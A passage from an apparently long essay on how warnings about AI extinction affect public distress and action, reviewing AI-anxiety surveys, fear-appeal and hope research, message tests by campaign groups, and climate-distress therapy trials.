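The researchers also seem to have counted people as anxious about a topic if they gave one anxious answer. For emptiness, 52% of participants agreed with the anxious statement and 57% disagreed with the calm one, yet the reported rate was 79%. The participants were whoever responded to an English-language form on social media, and about three-quarters were 30 or younger. The researchers excluded anyone who had ever had a mental disorder, which removed the people most likely to suffer. The survey was an early attempt at a neglected question, but its percentages don't describe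 the population of Saudi Arabia or of any other country.

### When fear of AI becomes a clinical problem

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a research review for clinicians, distinguishes five kinds of fear about AI. Four are the fears that people can't keep up with the technology, that it will take their jobs, that it will monitor them or make decisions nobody can explain, and that it will blur the line between humans and machines. The fifth, existential anxiety, is the fear that AI threatens human survival and the future of society. So Hye Jo, a psychiatrist at Yeungnam University in South Korea, thinks that media stories, warnings from prominent experts and a person's tendency to expect the worst can all strengthen this last fear.

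Jo treats AI anxiety, which is not a diagnosis, as a source of stress that can worsen existing problems, and says the evidence that it causes mental disorders is limited. In one study of 217 Romanian adults, stress from using AI accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety. The researchers measured both at the same time, so they could not tell whether AI made people anxious or anxious people found AI more stressful. Stress from using AI also has little to do with extinction.

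The same gap exists across the field. The questionnaire that Jo presents as the representative measure of AI anxiety has separate scores for learning to use AI, losing one's job to it, its wider social effects and humanlike machines, but not for fear of extinction. Even a large study using it would not show how Coxon's posts affected people.

Jo recommends teaching people about AI, because those who understand it better tend to be less anxious. That probably helps an accountant who is afraid of falling behind, but it may not reduce fear of extinction. In YouGov's poll at the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. People overrate their own knowledge, but the AI researchers who give high estimates of p(doom) have plenty of technical education.

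Jo also asks clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. A therapist can do this for a fear of elevators, since everyone knows roughly how safe elevators are. But experts disagree enormously about the threat from AI, and a therapist is in no position to decide between them. A therapist can treat insomnia without having an opinion on how dangerous AI is, so it makes more sense to follow Jo's other advice and look at the consequences of the fear, such as lost sleep, worse performance at work or school, withdrawal from other people and suicidal thoughts.

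### What therapists have noticed

According to *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times in October 2026 that talking about clients' fears of AI had become a regular part of her working day. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that it affected even clients who didn't work in technology.

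There is no reason to doubt her. Her account shows that some people find the subject painful enough to discuss with a therapist, but not how common they are. Colleagues who hear the same thing can learn from how she handles it. If 38% of adults are very concerned about AI and human survival, a therapist with 25 clients should expect nine or ten of them to feel that way, so the worry will come up in therapy even if every client originally came about something else.

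A therapist can't easily tell how anxious a client would have been without the warnings. A man who lies awake over AI this year may have lain awake over the climate in 2019 and Covid in 2020. If so, the warnings gave his anxiety a new subject without adding much to it. For a client who had never been anxious before September, the warnings may be the whole cause. Thompson's clients also live near the companies building AI, and many presumably know people who work there.

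Distress can also change over time, so a single poll or therapy session would show only one stage of a person's distress. One person who had followed the arguments for years without much trouble began having nightmares after losing confidence in the reasons for expecting slow progress. Another was shaken by Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post, but after about 18 months the prospect of extinction no longer felt raw and had become an ordinary fact about the world. A third put the fear aside for a few years, but it came back when they decided to do something about the danger.

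Single cases are even harder to interpret when they end in violence or suicide. Investigators may find that fear of extinction contributed to an attack or a suicide, but people rarely do such things for only one reason, and one case can't show how often fear of AI leads to them.

So many people are worried about AI that some of them will die by suicide for unrelated reasons. Quinnipiac's 38% corresponds to about 100 million American adults. Roughly 15 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so around 15,000 of those 100 million would die that way even if AI had no effect on anyone. Some of them will have talked about AI to friends or written about it online. To detect an effect, researchers would have to show that the suicide rate was higher among worried people than among similar people who weren't worried.

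Warnings should include some help in coping even though it is uncertain how much distress they cause. Someone who tells millions of people that they may soon die can add, in a sentence or two, that violence would be wrong and useless and that anyone thinking of suicide should contact a crisis line or a doctor. This takes so little effort that it is worth doing even if it helps very few people.

### People who think about extinction for a living

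Any serious psychological damage from the warnings should be easiest to see in people who hear them every working day. Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, has described a survey of 80 people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they consider especially important. The median respondent had six psychological problems, and 52% said such problems did at least moderate damage to their effectiveness.

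Few of them seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most were under chronic strain, meaning they still functioned but had trouble resting, staying motivated and keeping work out of the rest of their lives. The most common complaints were difficulty switching off from work (68%), feeling like an imposter (60%), burnout (59%) and guilt (56%). Only 22% reported a fear of death.

These rates do not look high compared with those for academics early in their careers, which come from large surveys by the journal Nature and several smaller studies of graduate students.

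| Problem | People working on AI safety and similar causes | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% have difficulty | 78% rank work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Feeling like an imposter | 60% | 42% often have such thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% report anxiety or worry | 17% to 39% have symptoms of a disorder |
| Depression | 29% report hopelessness or depression | 24% to 27% have symptoms of a disorder |
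| Loneliness | 32% report loneliness or isolation | 24% were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Leaving | 45% have considered cutting back or leaving | 51% have considered leaving over their mental health |

The columns measure slightly different things. For example, the survey of 80 people counted ordinary worry as anxiety, while the academic studies looked for symptoms of a disorder. People who are struggling may also have been more willing to answer a survey about mental health. But the academics seem to be about as distressed, and most of them don't study risks of human extinction.

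That points toward working conditions as the cause. Jobs in AI safety resemble early academic careers in their long hours, intense competition and shortage of permanent posts. Many people enter the field through fellowships that last a few months, then have to apply for another fellowship, a grant or a job. MATS, one of the best-known of these programs, has recently accepted 4% to 7% of applicants. These conditions could make people anxious and exhausted even if they were studying something harmless.

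AI safety has more money than most academic fields, so if its workers are just as unhappy, the subject itself may be causing some of their distress. Their complaints are ambiguous, because a researcher would report being unable to stop thinking about work whether she was worried about her contract ending in March or believed that her children's lives depended on the work. People who were already anxious may also be more likely to choose a career in preventing catastrophes. A survey of 80 people, some of whom work on animal welfare, can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to compare people who have similar jobs but very different estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

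The cause of the distress would affect what kind of help to offer. If short contracts are to blame, employers could do more good by offering longer ones than by paying for a grief workshop. Duleba's exercises would be more useful to someone grieving for the future.

### How much the missing number matters

None of these surveys shows how many members of the public are impaired by fear of extinction. Whether the warnings are worthwhile depends heavily on that number. In the earlier example, a warning that deprived 100 million people of five weeks of good life each did more good than harm only if the risk of extinction was above about 3%.

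Quinnipiac's polling suggests that about 100 million Americans are very concerned, but there is no evidence that a typical one of them has lost five weeks to worry. In The Argument's poll, 2% of adults, or about 5 million people, expected extinction and also ranked AI among their top two issues. If only about that many people lost five weeks each, the total loss would fall from roughly 10 million years of good life to about 500,000, and the warning would be worthwhile at any risk above about 0.15%.

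The figure of 5 million could easily be too low, because political priorities are only a rough guide to distress and The Argument ran its poll before the September warnings. If the risk of extinction is less than 0.01%, as LeCun estimates, the warning would do net harm whether it badly affects 5 million people or 100 million. But for anyone who puts the risk at 1%, whether the warning should go out depends on which of those numbers is closer to the truth.

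## Whether fear makes people act or turn away

Extinction warnings are worth the distress they cause only if people respond to them usefully. The earlier example assumed that a warning would lead governments to remove one-thousandth of the risk. If frightened people look away instead, the warning removes none of it and they suffer for nothing. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about which response is more likely, drawing mostly on messages about smoking, disease and dangerous driving.

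### Judging the threat, then the remedy

The Extended Parallel Process Model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, is one of the most widely used theories. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* credits Witte with bringing fear itself back into the theory of fear appeals. In Witte's model, people who receive a frightening message make two judgments, one after the other.

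People who read a warning first judge the threat by considering how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious and close, they become frightened and go on to judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it.

If both answers are yes, she takes the action, which Witte calls danger control. If either answer is no, she is still afraid, so she tries to reduce the fear instead. She may stop reading, decide that the warning is exaggerated, or turn against the person who gave it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of stories meant to prevent heavy drinking, calls this fear control. More fear strengthens whichever response she has, so a more alarming message should produce more action among people who feel able to act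 and more denial among people who don't.

Suppose a bus driver reads this on her phone: "Companies are racing to build AI far smarter than any human. A senior researcher at one of them puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%." The harm could hardly be worse, and her children would die too, but the warning doesn't mention anything she could do. According to the model, she will scroll on, or tell herself that people have always predicted the end of the world.

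The same warning could include three more sentences: "Governments could stop this race, because it depends on a few thousand experts and some very expensive machines. Politicians notice when voters call about something. Here is your representative's number, and the call takes three minutes." The threat would be the same, but she would now have a reason to think that calling could work and that she could do it. The model predicts that more readers like her would call.

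*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, uses nearly the same sequence. It compares taking the danger seriously to getting a cancer diagnosis, because the problem seems too big for one person to affect. It then suggests writing a letter, going to a protest, donating or joining a community, and assures readers that these things are "not that hard" and have "a real impact". The first claim is easy to accept, but a skeptical reader would want evidence for the second.

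Danger control is a form of problem-focused coping, and fear control is a form of emotion-focused coping. Critics of coping advice could therefore cite the model to argue that relieving fear might replace action. But people who can't see anything to do will try to relieve their fear anyway, and denial is an easy way to do it. Coping advice at least gives them a way to relieve it without disbelieving the warning.

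One weakness of the model is that disbelief can look like fear control even when someone has considered the evidence and found it poor. PauseAI makes this mistake when it attributes the belief that AI safety is a cult or a corporate conspiracy mainly to the comfort it provides. Valentine argued similarly from the other side, tracing fear of AI to old emotional pain.

### What 248 experimental samples showed

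*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, some participants got a frightening message, while others got a milder one, a neutral one or none. Researchers then compared the two groups' attitudes, intentions or behavior.

The frightening messages had a modest effect, moving people an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

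| Type of fear appeal | Average effect | Share of the comparison group that a typical recipient outscored |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 61% |
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 67% |
| Has no such statement | 0.21 | 58% |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 67% |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 58% |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 65% |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 59% |

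Messages with efficacy statements had about twice the effect of messages without them. Such a statement might say that condoms greatly reduce the risk of HIV and are easy to use. Messages without these statements still helped on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. So the evidence supports Witte's claim that efficacy matters, but not the stronger claim that fear without efficacy does harm.

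The messages in the table also differed in other ways, so efficacy may not explain the whole gap. Experiments that varied efficacy directly are more convincing. In one by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect on the intentions of 277 people when efficacy was low (−0.01), but a large effect on 278 others when it was high (0.81). In a few smaller experiments, with samples of 22 to 42 people, low-efficacy messages had the opposite of the intended effect, but chance could easily explain those results.

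In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones. So a campaigner who has already said that AI might kill everyone probably gains little by describing how that would happen.

Despite these results, opponents of fear appeals still hold that fear triggers defensive reactions and works only in rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Neither side has much evidence about what people eventually do. In roughly four-fifths of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behavior, and in that study a frightening flipchart made no difference to how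 many people got a tetanus vaccine.

Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the 2015 analysis, advised against relying on fear alone. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) quotes her as saying that teaching people the skills they need "will likely be more effective in most contexts". For AI, this could include a class on how to lobby a member of Congress.

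### From cigarettes to extinction

A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit herself. Someone who calls a senator about AI barely reduces her own risk, and she benefits from other people's calls even if she never makes one. Almost anyone can make the call, but whether it works depends on what many strangers do. So an AI warning, unlike an anti-smoking message, has to persuade people that others will act too.

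Only 13 of the 248 samples dealt with the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.45. This is mildly encouraging for people who warn about shared dangers, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether fear works as well for such dangers as it does in medicine.

A 1965 experiment in the collection, by Powell, compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The threat to the family had a large positive effect (0.84), the threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01), and the threat to the listener seemed to backfire (−0.52). This is weak evidence, since there were at most 28 people for each threat, but it suggests that "your children could die" may move people more than "humanity could go extinct", even though extinction would include their children's deaths.

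The science on AI risk is also less settled than the science on smoking. Hardly anyone still disputes that smoking causes cancer, but people who hear that AI may kill everyone also hear well-known experts call the idea nonsense. If they reject the threat before considering what to do about it, giving them a phone number won't help.

It is also harder for a campaigner to be honest than for a doctor, who can truthfully say that quitting smoking will lower a patient's risk. Nobody can promise that calling a senator will prevent extinction, and a campaign that did would be offering a kind of reassurance. A campaign could honestly say that politicians respond to public pressure, that nobody knows whether the pressure will be enough, and that a call takes little effort.

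### Which messages people find compelling

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to act on AI risk, ran the most direct test of extinction messages. In October 2025, it worked with the agency Blue State to test 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that existential risk did worst of six themes. Jobs did best, followed by children. The other themes were inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, who liked the extinction messages more than most people did, existential risk came fourth.

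Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which were the most and least compelling. This keeps people from calling every message important, but it measures only how compelling each message is compared with the others, not how many people it would move to act. Suppose 3% of people would call a politician after reading about jobs and 2% after reading about extinction. The extinction message would rank lower, but it could still prompt millions of calls.

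The test also measured what people said, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or contacted anyone. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the worry to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The winning theme might therefore lead more people to take evening courses than to call Congress.

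Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain the poor result with terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves psychologically against reminders of death. On this view, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention, but they then dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI warnings. In research on other topics, Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions, using 89 samples whose messages mentioned death, and confirmed none of them.

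A different version of the theory may fit people who build AI. Some of the death-related messages asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average effect was slightly negative (−0.11), but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be positive. An engineer who is proud of his work on AI is in a similar position when somebody tells him it could kill everyone. PauseAI quotes Bengio on how hard it is "in terms of your ego" to accept that decades of one's own work might be dangerous, though he eventually did accept it.

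Trippenbach and colleagues' other explanations seem more plausible. People are bad at imagining exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic. They also engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. One objection is that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that millions of people then remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, whereas nobody has a memory of losing control of a superintelligence.

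They recommend campaigning on jobs and children, then using that support to win safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that the campaign might win only parental controls for chatbots. People who want an international ban on superintelligence have particular reason to be cautious about this plan. A voter who joined because she feared for her job might be satisfied with a generous retraining program, and the race to superintelligence would continue.

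### Changing minds about extinction

An hour-long talk can do more than a one-line message. Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and 89 audience members filled in a survey before and after. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Soares wrote the study with Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who led the discussion and raised objections.

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports that the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% and that 61% of people didn't change their answer. The effect was stronger among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher figure afterward and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts,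 two gave a lower figure and none gave a higher one.

These results count somewhat against the idea that people can't bear to think about extinction. The newcomers spent an hour on the subject and didn't respond with disbelief. But they had chosen to come, and another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If some of those 40 left because they found the talk unbearable, the results would exclude the people who turned away. The study also had no comparison group, and its surveys measured what people believed, not whether they were frightened or what they planned to do.

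In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that extinction stories distract people from the harm AI already does. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits.

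People were much more worried about immediate harms, such as biased systems, than about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, summarizes the main finding: the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. In a University of Zurich news release, Gilardi said the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

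That is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to ordinary readers, at least over the few minutes of an experiment. It doesn't extend to governments, because a reader can worry about two things at once, but a ministry with ten AI specialists can't assign all of them to both a superintelligence treaty and biased hiring software. The same review notes that the experiments don't settle whether extinction talk affects funding and regulation.

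If worry about extinction doesn't displace worry about jobs, campaigners can talk about both and let different listeners respond to different dangers. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, so their experiments can't show whether the worried readers acted on it.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Climate researchers have come closer to measuring action. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share information on social media. They also gave participants the tedious task of searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The team paid to plant a tree for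 each page a participant completed, up to eight.

The effect of the gloomy message depended on what the researchers measured. It raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than anything else they tried. But people who read it planted fewer trees than people who read a passage of literature. The message also reduced support for climate policy among people who began with low to moderate belief in climate change.

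This looks like the pattern Witte's model predicts. Sharing a post is easy, but planting a few trees may seem pointless to someone who has just read about climate collapse. The researchers themselves suggest that vivid descriptions of the danger could have made individual efforts feel futile.

People may also have planted fewer trees because they ran out of time or patience, since the messages that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. Writing a letter to a child in the future wasn't especially gloomy, and it raised policy support more than any other message (by 2.6%), yet it also reduced tree planting. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other messages, not including the gloomy one, appeared to increase tree planting. Fear may therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

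A tree-planting task is also a poor measure of political action, since a person could reasonably decide that planting trees does too little against climate change and call her senator about a carbon tax instead. But the finding about skeptics is more worrying, because it concerns support for policy, which is what campaigners want. If people respond to warnings about AI in the same way, a frightening advertisement shown to everyone could increase support for regulation among believers while making some doubters more hostile to it.

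Personal relevance doesn't guarantee action either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports a later contest of the same kind, in which telling people their own carbon footprint didn't change their behavior. People also seem to be poor at guessing what will work. Before the results of the 63-country experiment were known, neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict the effects on tree planting among the American participants.

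### What happened after September 2026

Ten months before Coxon resigned, Trippenbach and colleagues pointed out that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose when hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

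The claim that extinction warnings can't hold the public's attention looks much weaker now. Coxon's first post alone drew 169 million views. In the following weeks, polls by POLITICO and Quinnipiac found that most Americans saw AI as a possible threat to humanity.

The views and shares don't show that the warnings got people to act, since the climate experiment suggests a gloomy message would spread whatever people do next. Neither poll measured action, and The Argument asked voters about their priorities before the resignation, so its poll can't show whether AI has since become one of them.

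Calls to lawmakers and membership of campaign groups would be a better test of mobilization. But comparable figures from before and after September are hard to find, and a sudden rise in either could also reflect anger about jobs or data centers. The events of September show that Trippenbach and colleagues underestimated how much attention an extinction warning could get, but they don't yet show that the researchers were wrong about mobilization.

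Coxon's warning also differed from the messages in their test. Those were short lines without a known speaker, while his came from an insider who had given up valuable shares and whose colleagues publicly agreed with him. He said that AI could kill everyone before 2030 or so, which made the danger personal for nearly everyone alive. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that the source of a message matters a great deal, but too few experiments described the source well enough for them to check.

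But his posts were weak on efficacy, because the remedy was for governments and companies to carry out. In November, Bregman and Wiblin tried to fill that gap with lists of things ordinary people could do. If those lists didn't reach enough people, Witte's model predicts that much of the fear will turn into avoidance, and polls will show concern fading. Worry about AI ending the human race did fade after the 2023 warnings, but that may be because people got used to chatbots, not because they were avoiding the subject.

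### An advertisement that skipped the argument

In November 2026, MIRI began "Do Not Accept", a publicity campaign made with Don't Panic. The name likens superintelligence to an agreement that people never read. MIRI's chief executive said companies were racing to build it and "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it". MIRI planned to show a video in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York.

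The LessWrong user rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, was glad to see MIRI spend money on publicity but didn't expect its video to convince anyone new to the subject. The video says superintelligence threatens everything viewers love, but gives no reason to think so. Neither the video nor the website defines superintelligence, and some viewers might take the word to mean today's AI, since President Trump had started calling AI "Super Intelligence".

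The main objection was that the video didn't connect the feeling it produced to the action it proposed. In a typical emotional appeal, rcc explained, people learn about something, feel bad about it, and then hear what to do to stop it. Viewers of this video feel bad about human extinction, which nearly everyone already opposes, and then hear that they should stop superintelligence. Those who don't see how the two are connected have no reason to act. rcc compared the video to an advertisement that read "The scientists are trying to kill you" and gave the address of a website opposing science.

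Caleb Biddulph replied that the campaign seemed fine. He said many people already distrust AI companies and know from films such as *The Terminator* that AI might turn on humans. He added that people who enjoy arguments already have many introductions to AI safety, while others respond better if the feeling comes first and the reasons later. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because a cause that never advertises looks like one that few people care about.

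POLITICO's poll partly supports Biddulph. If 63% of Americans already see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, most viewers don't need a film to connect AI with extinction. But many of them may not connect extinction with a race that someone could stop, and a campaign most needs to persuade the viewers who see less risk.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' data give some support to rcc. In 16 of their samples, researchers paired the frightening message with either strong or weak arguments. The simple average effect was about 0.5 for the eight samples with strong arguments and close to zero for the eight with weak ones. The samples were small and the results varied widely, so this is only weak evidence that fear works better when it comes with strong arguments.

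MIRI could fill the gap by adding two sentences to the video: "Companies are trying to build AI smarter than all of us, and nobody knows how to make it do what we want. Your representative can help stop them." The first explains why superintelligence might kill the people in the video, and the second gives viewers something to do about it before the film starts.

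## What coping and hope messages do to distress and to action

A message that makes people less frightened of AI might leave them just as willing to call a senator, or it might make them stop caring. Researchers would have to measure both distress and willingness to act after the same message to find out. Nobody appears to have done this for AI extinction, but climate psychologists have studied hope and action for more than a decade. The comparison is imperfect because few experts expect climate change to kill everyone, and people can at least cut their own carbon emissions.

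### Good news about carbon emissions

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, used this news to test whether optimism motivates people. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than people who read the pessimistic one, but they were also less motivated to act on climate change. Contrary to expectations, the optimistic message did not make them feel more capable of helping.

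In a separate survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that negative emotions correlated strongly with motivation and with the belief that action works. Hope correlated much more weakly with both.

These results are among the strongest evidence for critics who fear that comfort makes people stop trying. But the optimistic message was closer to reassurance than to a coping message, because it said the problem was getting worse more slowly. Readers who believed it had reason to feel less worry and urgency. The equivalent for AI would be "Researchers made great progress on alignment this year, and the companies are starting to slow down." Sabien and Duleba offer comfort without any such news, so the experiment doesn't show how their essays would affect readers' motivation.

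The main comparison was also between good news and bad news, so part of the gap in motivation may have come from the pessimistic message raising it rather than the optimistic message lowering it.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes related experiments on how climate appeals end. Pessimistic and fatalistic endings both produced stronger emotions, and people with stronger emotions were more likely to believe that their own actions could influence climate change. This counts against Witte's model, in which a fatalistic message should make people feel helpless. But the experiments measured people's beliefs about their influence, which are easier to change than their behaviour. People who already felt capable may also have reacted more strongly to the endings.

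### What people are hopeful about

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) is the most complete summary of this research. "Hopium" is a joking name for hope that, like opium, makes people feel better while they do nothing. The paper combines 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change, where engagement could mean anything from eating less meat to lobbying officials.

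On average, more hopeful people were slightly more engaged. The correlation was 0.18 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so hope accounted for only about 3% of the differences between people in engagement. The source of the hope mattered much more. People tended to be more engaged when their hope came from thinking about actions they could take (a correlation of 0.40), and less engaged when it came from believing climate change wasn't a serious problem or would solve itself (−0.40).

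For AI, the first kind of hope might be "If enough of us call, Congress will back a treaty." The second might be "I'm hopeful, because superintelligence is probably impossible." A pollster who asked only "Do you feel hopeful about AI?" would count both people as hopeful.

The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala had drawn this distinction years earlier, in a 2012 article that separated "constructive" hope from hope based on denial, as summarized in NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*. She also studied how 12-year-olds cope with climate change. According to Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, she found that problem-focused and meaning-focused coping were both associated with more environmental engagement, while playing down the seriousness of the problem was associated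 with less.

*Maintaining Resilience and Well-Being in the Era of Climate Change* adds that meaning-focused coping predicted better mental health in young Swedes. This kind of coping therefore has the best evidence of going with both wellbeing and action. That is encouraging for Sabien's advice, which is mostly about finding value in doing one's best.

Doubt can be useful too. Among Americans surveyed in 2013 who accepted that the planet might be warming, those who hoped people would deal with warming were more willing to take political action. The link was stronger in people who also doubted that humanity was doing enough. People who trusted God, nature or technology to fix the problem were less willing to act.

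These correlations don't show that hope causes action. Joining a campaign may make people hopeful because they meet others who are working on the problem, or a cheerful, energetic temperament may make people both hopeful and active. Every purely correlational study that Geiger and colleagues found measured hope and engagement at the same time, so none could show which came first.

Experiments can separate cause from effect, and their results are less impressive. Researchers tried 33 ways of making people more hopeful, which on average raised engagement by only 0.08 standard deviations. At that size, a typical recipient scored higher than about 53% of the comparison group. The effect varied with the method.

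| What people received | Number of tests | Average effect on engagement | Share of the comparison group that a typical recipient outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training program or long computer simulation | 2 | 0.49 | 69% |
| A message that the reader's own actions can help | 2 | 0.18 | 57% |
| A message about why the problem matters | 6 | 0.12 | 55% |
| A message that society can solve the problem | 12 | 0.05 | 52% |
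| A message that action would keep conditions as they are | 3 | −0.19 | 42% |

Only the first result is clearly larger than chance would produce, and it comes from two studies. The negative result in the last row is hard to interpret because those studies compared the hopeful message with a warning about severe losses. If the warning motivated people, the result could be negative even if the hopeful message discouraged no one.

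The most common kind of hopeful message, that society can solve the problem, had almost no effect. This suggests that it does little for campaigners who rely on it, but it is also evidence against the fear that such messages make people complacent.

Hope may not be what makes the successful methods work. When Geiger and colleagues excluded one unusual study, the methods that raised hope the most did not raise engagement more than the others. For example, learning how to lobby a city council might make a person feel more hopeful and lobby more, without the hope causing the lobbying.

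These experiments also can't show whether hope prevents burnout over years of work, because researchers measured engagement immediately in 21 of the 24. Only one of the 46 studies involved committed activists, the people most likely to burn out.

### A teenager on video

Benoit and colleagues tested how the same videos affected both distress and action. They randomly assigned American teenagers aged 14 to 18 to watch one of three 110-second videos, all filmed like TikTok selfies with the same 16-year-old actor. In the hopeful video, she described the harm climate change does and then what she and others had done about it, such as getting the mayor to add bike lanes. In the defeatist video, she described the harm and said that nobody cared and she didn't know what to do. In the third, she talked about a favorite book.

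The hopeful video was closer to a coping message than the news about emissions was, because it began by admitting the danger. The 932 teenagers in the analysis answered the same questions before and after watching.

Those who saw the hopeful video rose further on two simple scales, which measured how hopeful they felt about climate change and how able they felt to help. When asked for the first word that came to mind about climate change, they most often wrote "hope", while those who saw the defeatist video most often wrote "death". But on the study's main questionnaire about hope, the hopeful and defeatist videos did about equally well, and both did better than the video about the book.

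The hopeful video did not reduce anxiety any more than the video about the book did, and it did not change what the teenagers said they intended to do over the next six months. With about 310 people in each group, the trial would probably have detected a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation in those intentions. So this message produced neither the harm that critics fear nor the relief that advocates want. A two-minute video may be too short to have much effect.

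### Treating the distress directly

Therapy has done better at relieving distress. Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) recruited 60 people aged 23 to 73 for a trial of online cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change habits of thought and behavior that keep them distressed. Half got eight weeks of treatment with a therapist's support, and the other half went on a waiting list.

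The treated group ended up 0.79 standard deviations less distressed about climate change than the waiting-list group, so a typical treated person was less distressed than about 79% of the people still waiting. Depression and stress also fell, but the treatment had no clear effect on general anxiety or insomnia. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to overstate its benefit, because people who expect therapy soon may put off other ways of getting better.

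Lindhe and colleagues found no significant difference in pro-environmental behavior and concluded that the therapy reduced distress without reducing action. This is the most important finding for advocates of coping help, because the relief came from treatment and not from good news about the climate. But a trial with 30 people in each group would fail to detect a drop of a third of a standard deviation about three times out of four. The result makes a large loss of motivation unlikely, though a moderate one is still quite possible.

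Recent reviews have found little else of this quality. Brandt, De Prisco and colleagues (2026), in *Climate-Related and Nature-Based Interventions for Mental Health*, examined 28 earlier reviews covering 344 studies. They rated the evidence for psychological and social help with the effects of climate change as having very low credibility.

The evidence that time in nature makes people less tense and tired was better, though still only moderate, and those programs had nothing to do with climate change. Brandt and colleagues think that anyone planning help for climate distress must for now rely largely on what has worked for other problems. The same is true of help for fear of AI, and time in nature probably relieves tension whichever of the two a person is worried about.

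Bhupati, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Nature‐Based and Community‐Level Responses to Climate Distress in Young People*, looked for evaluations of group programs. They started with more than 10,000 references and ended with 11 studies. In ten of them, researchers relied on interviews, group discussions and participants' own reflections. Participants often said they had felt alone and helpless and now felt they belonged. Their accounts help in designing a program, but people who enjoyed a program and stayed to the end are likely to speak well of it.

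### Joanna Macy and the uses of despair

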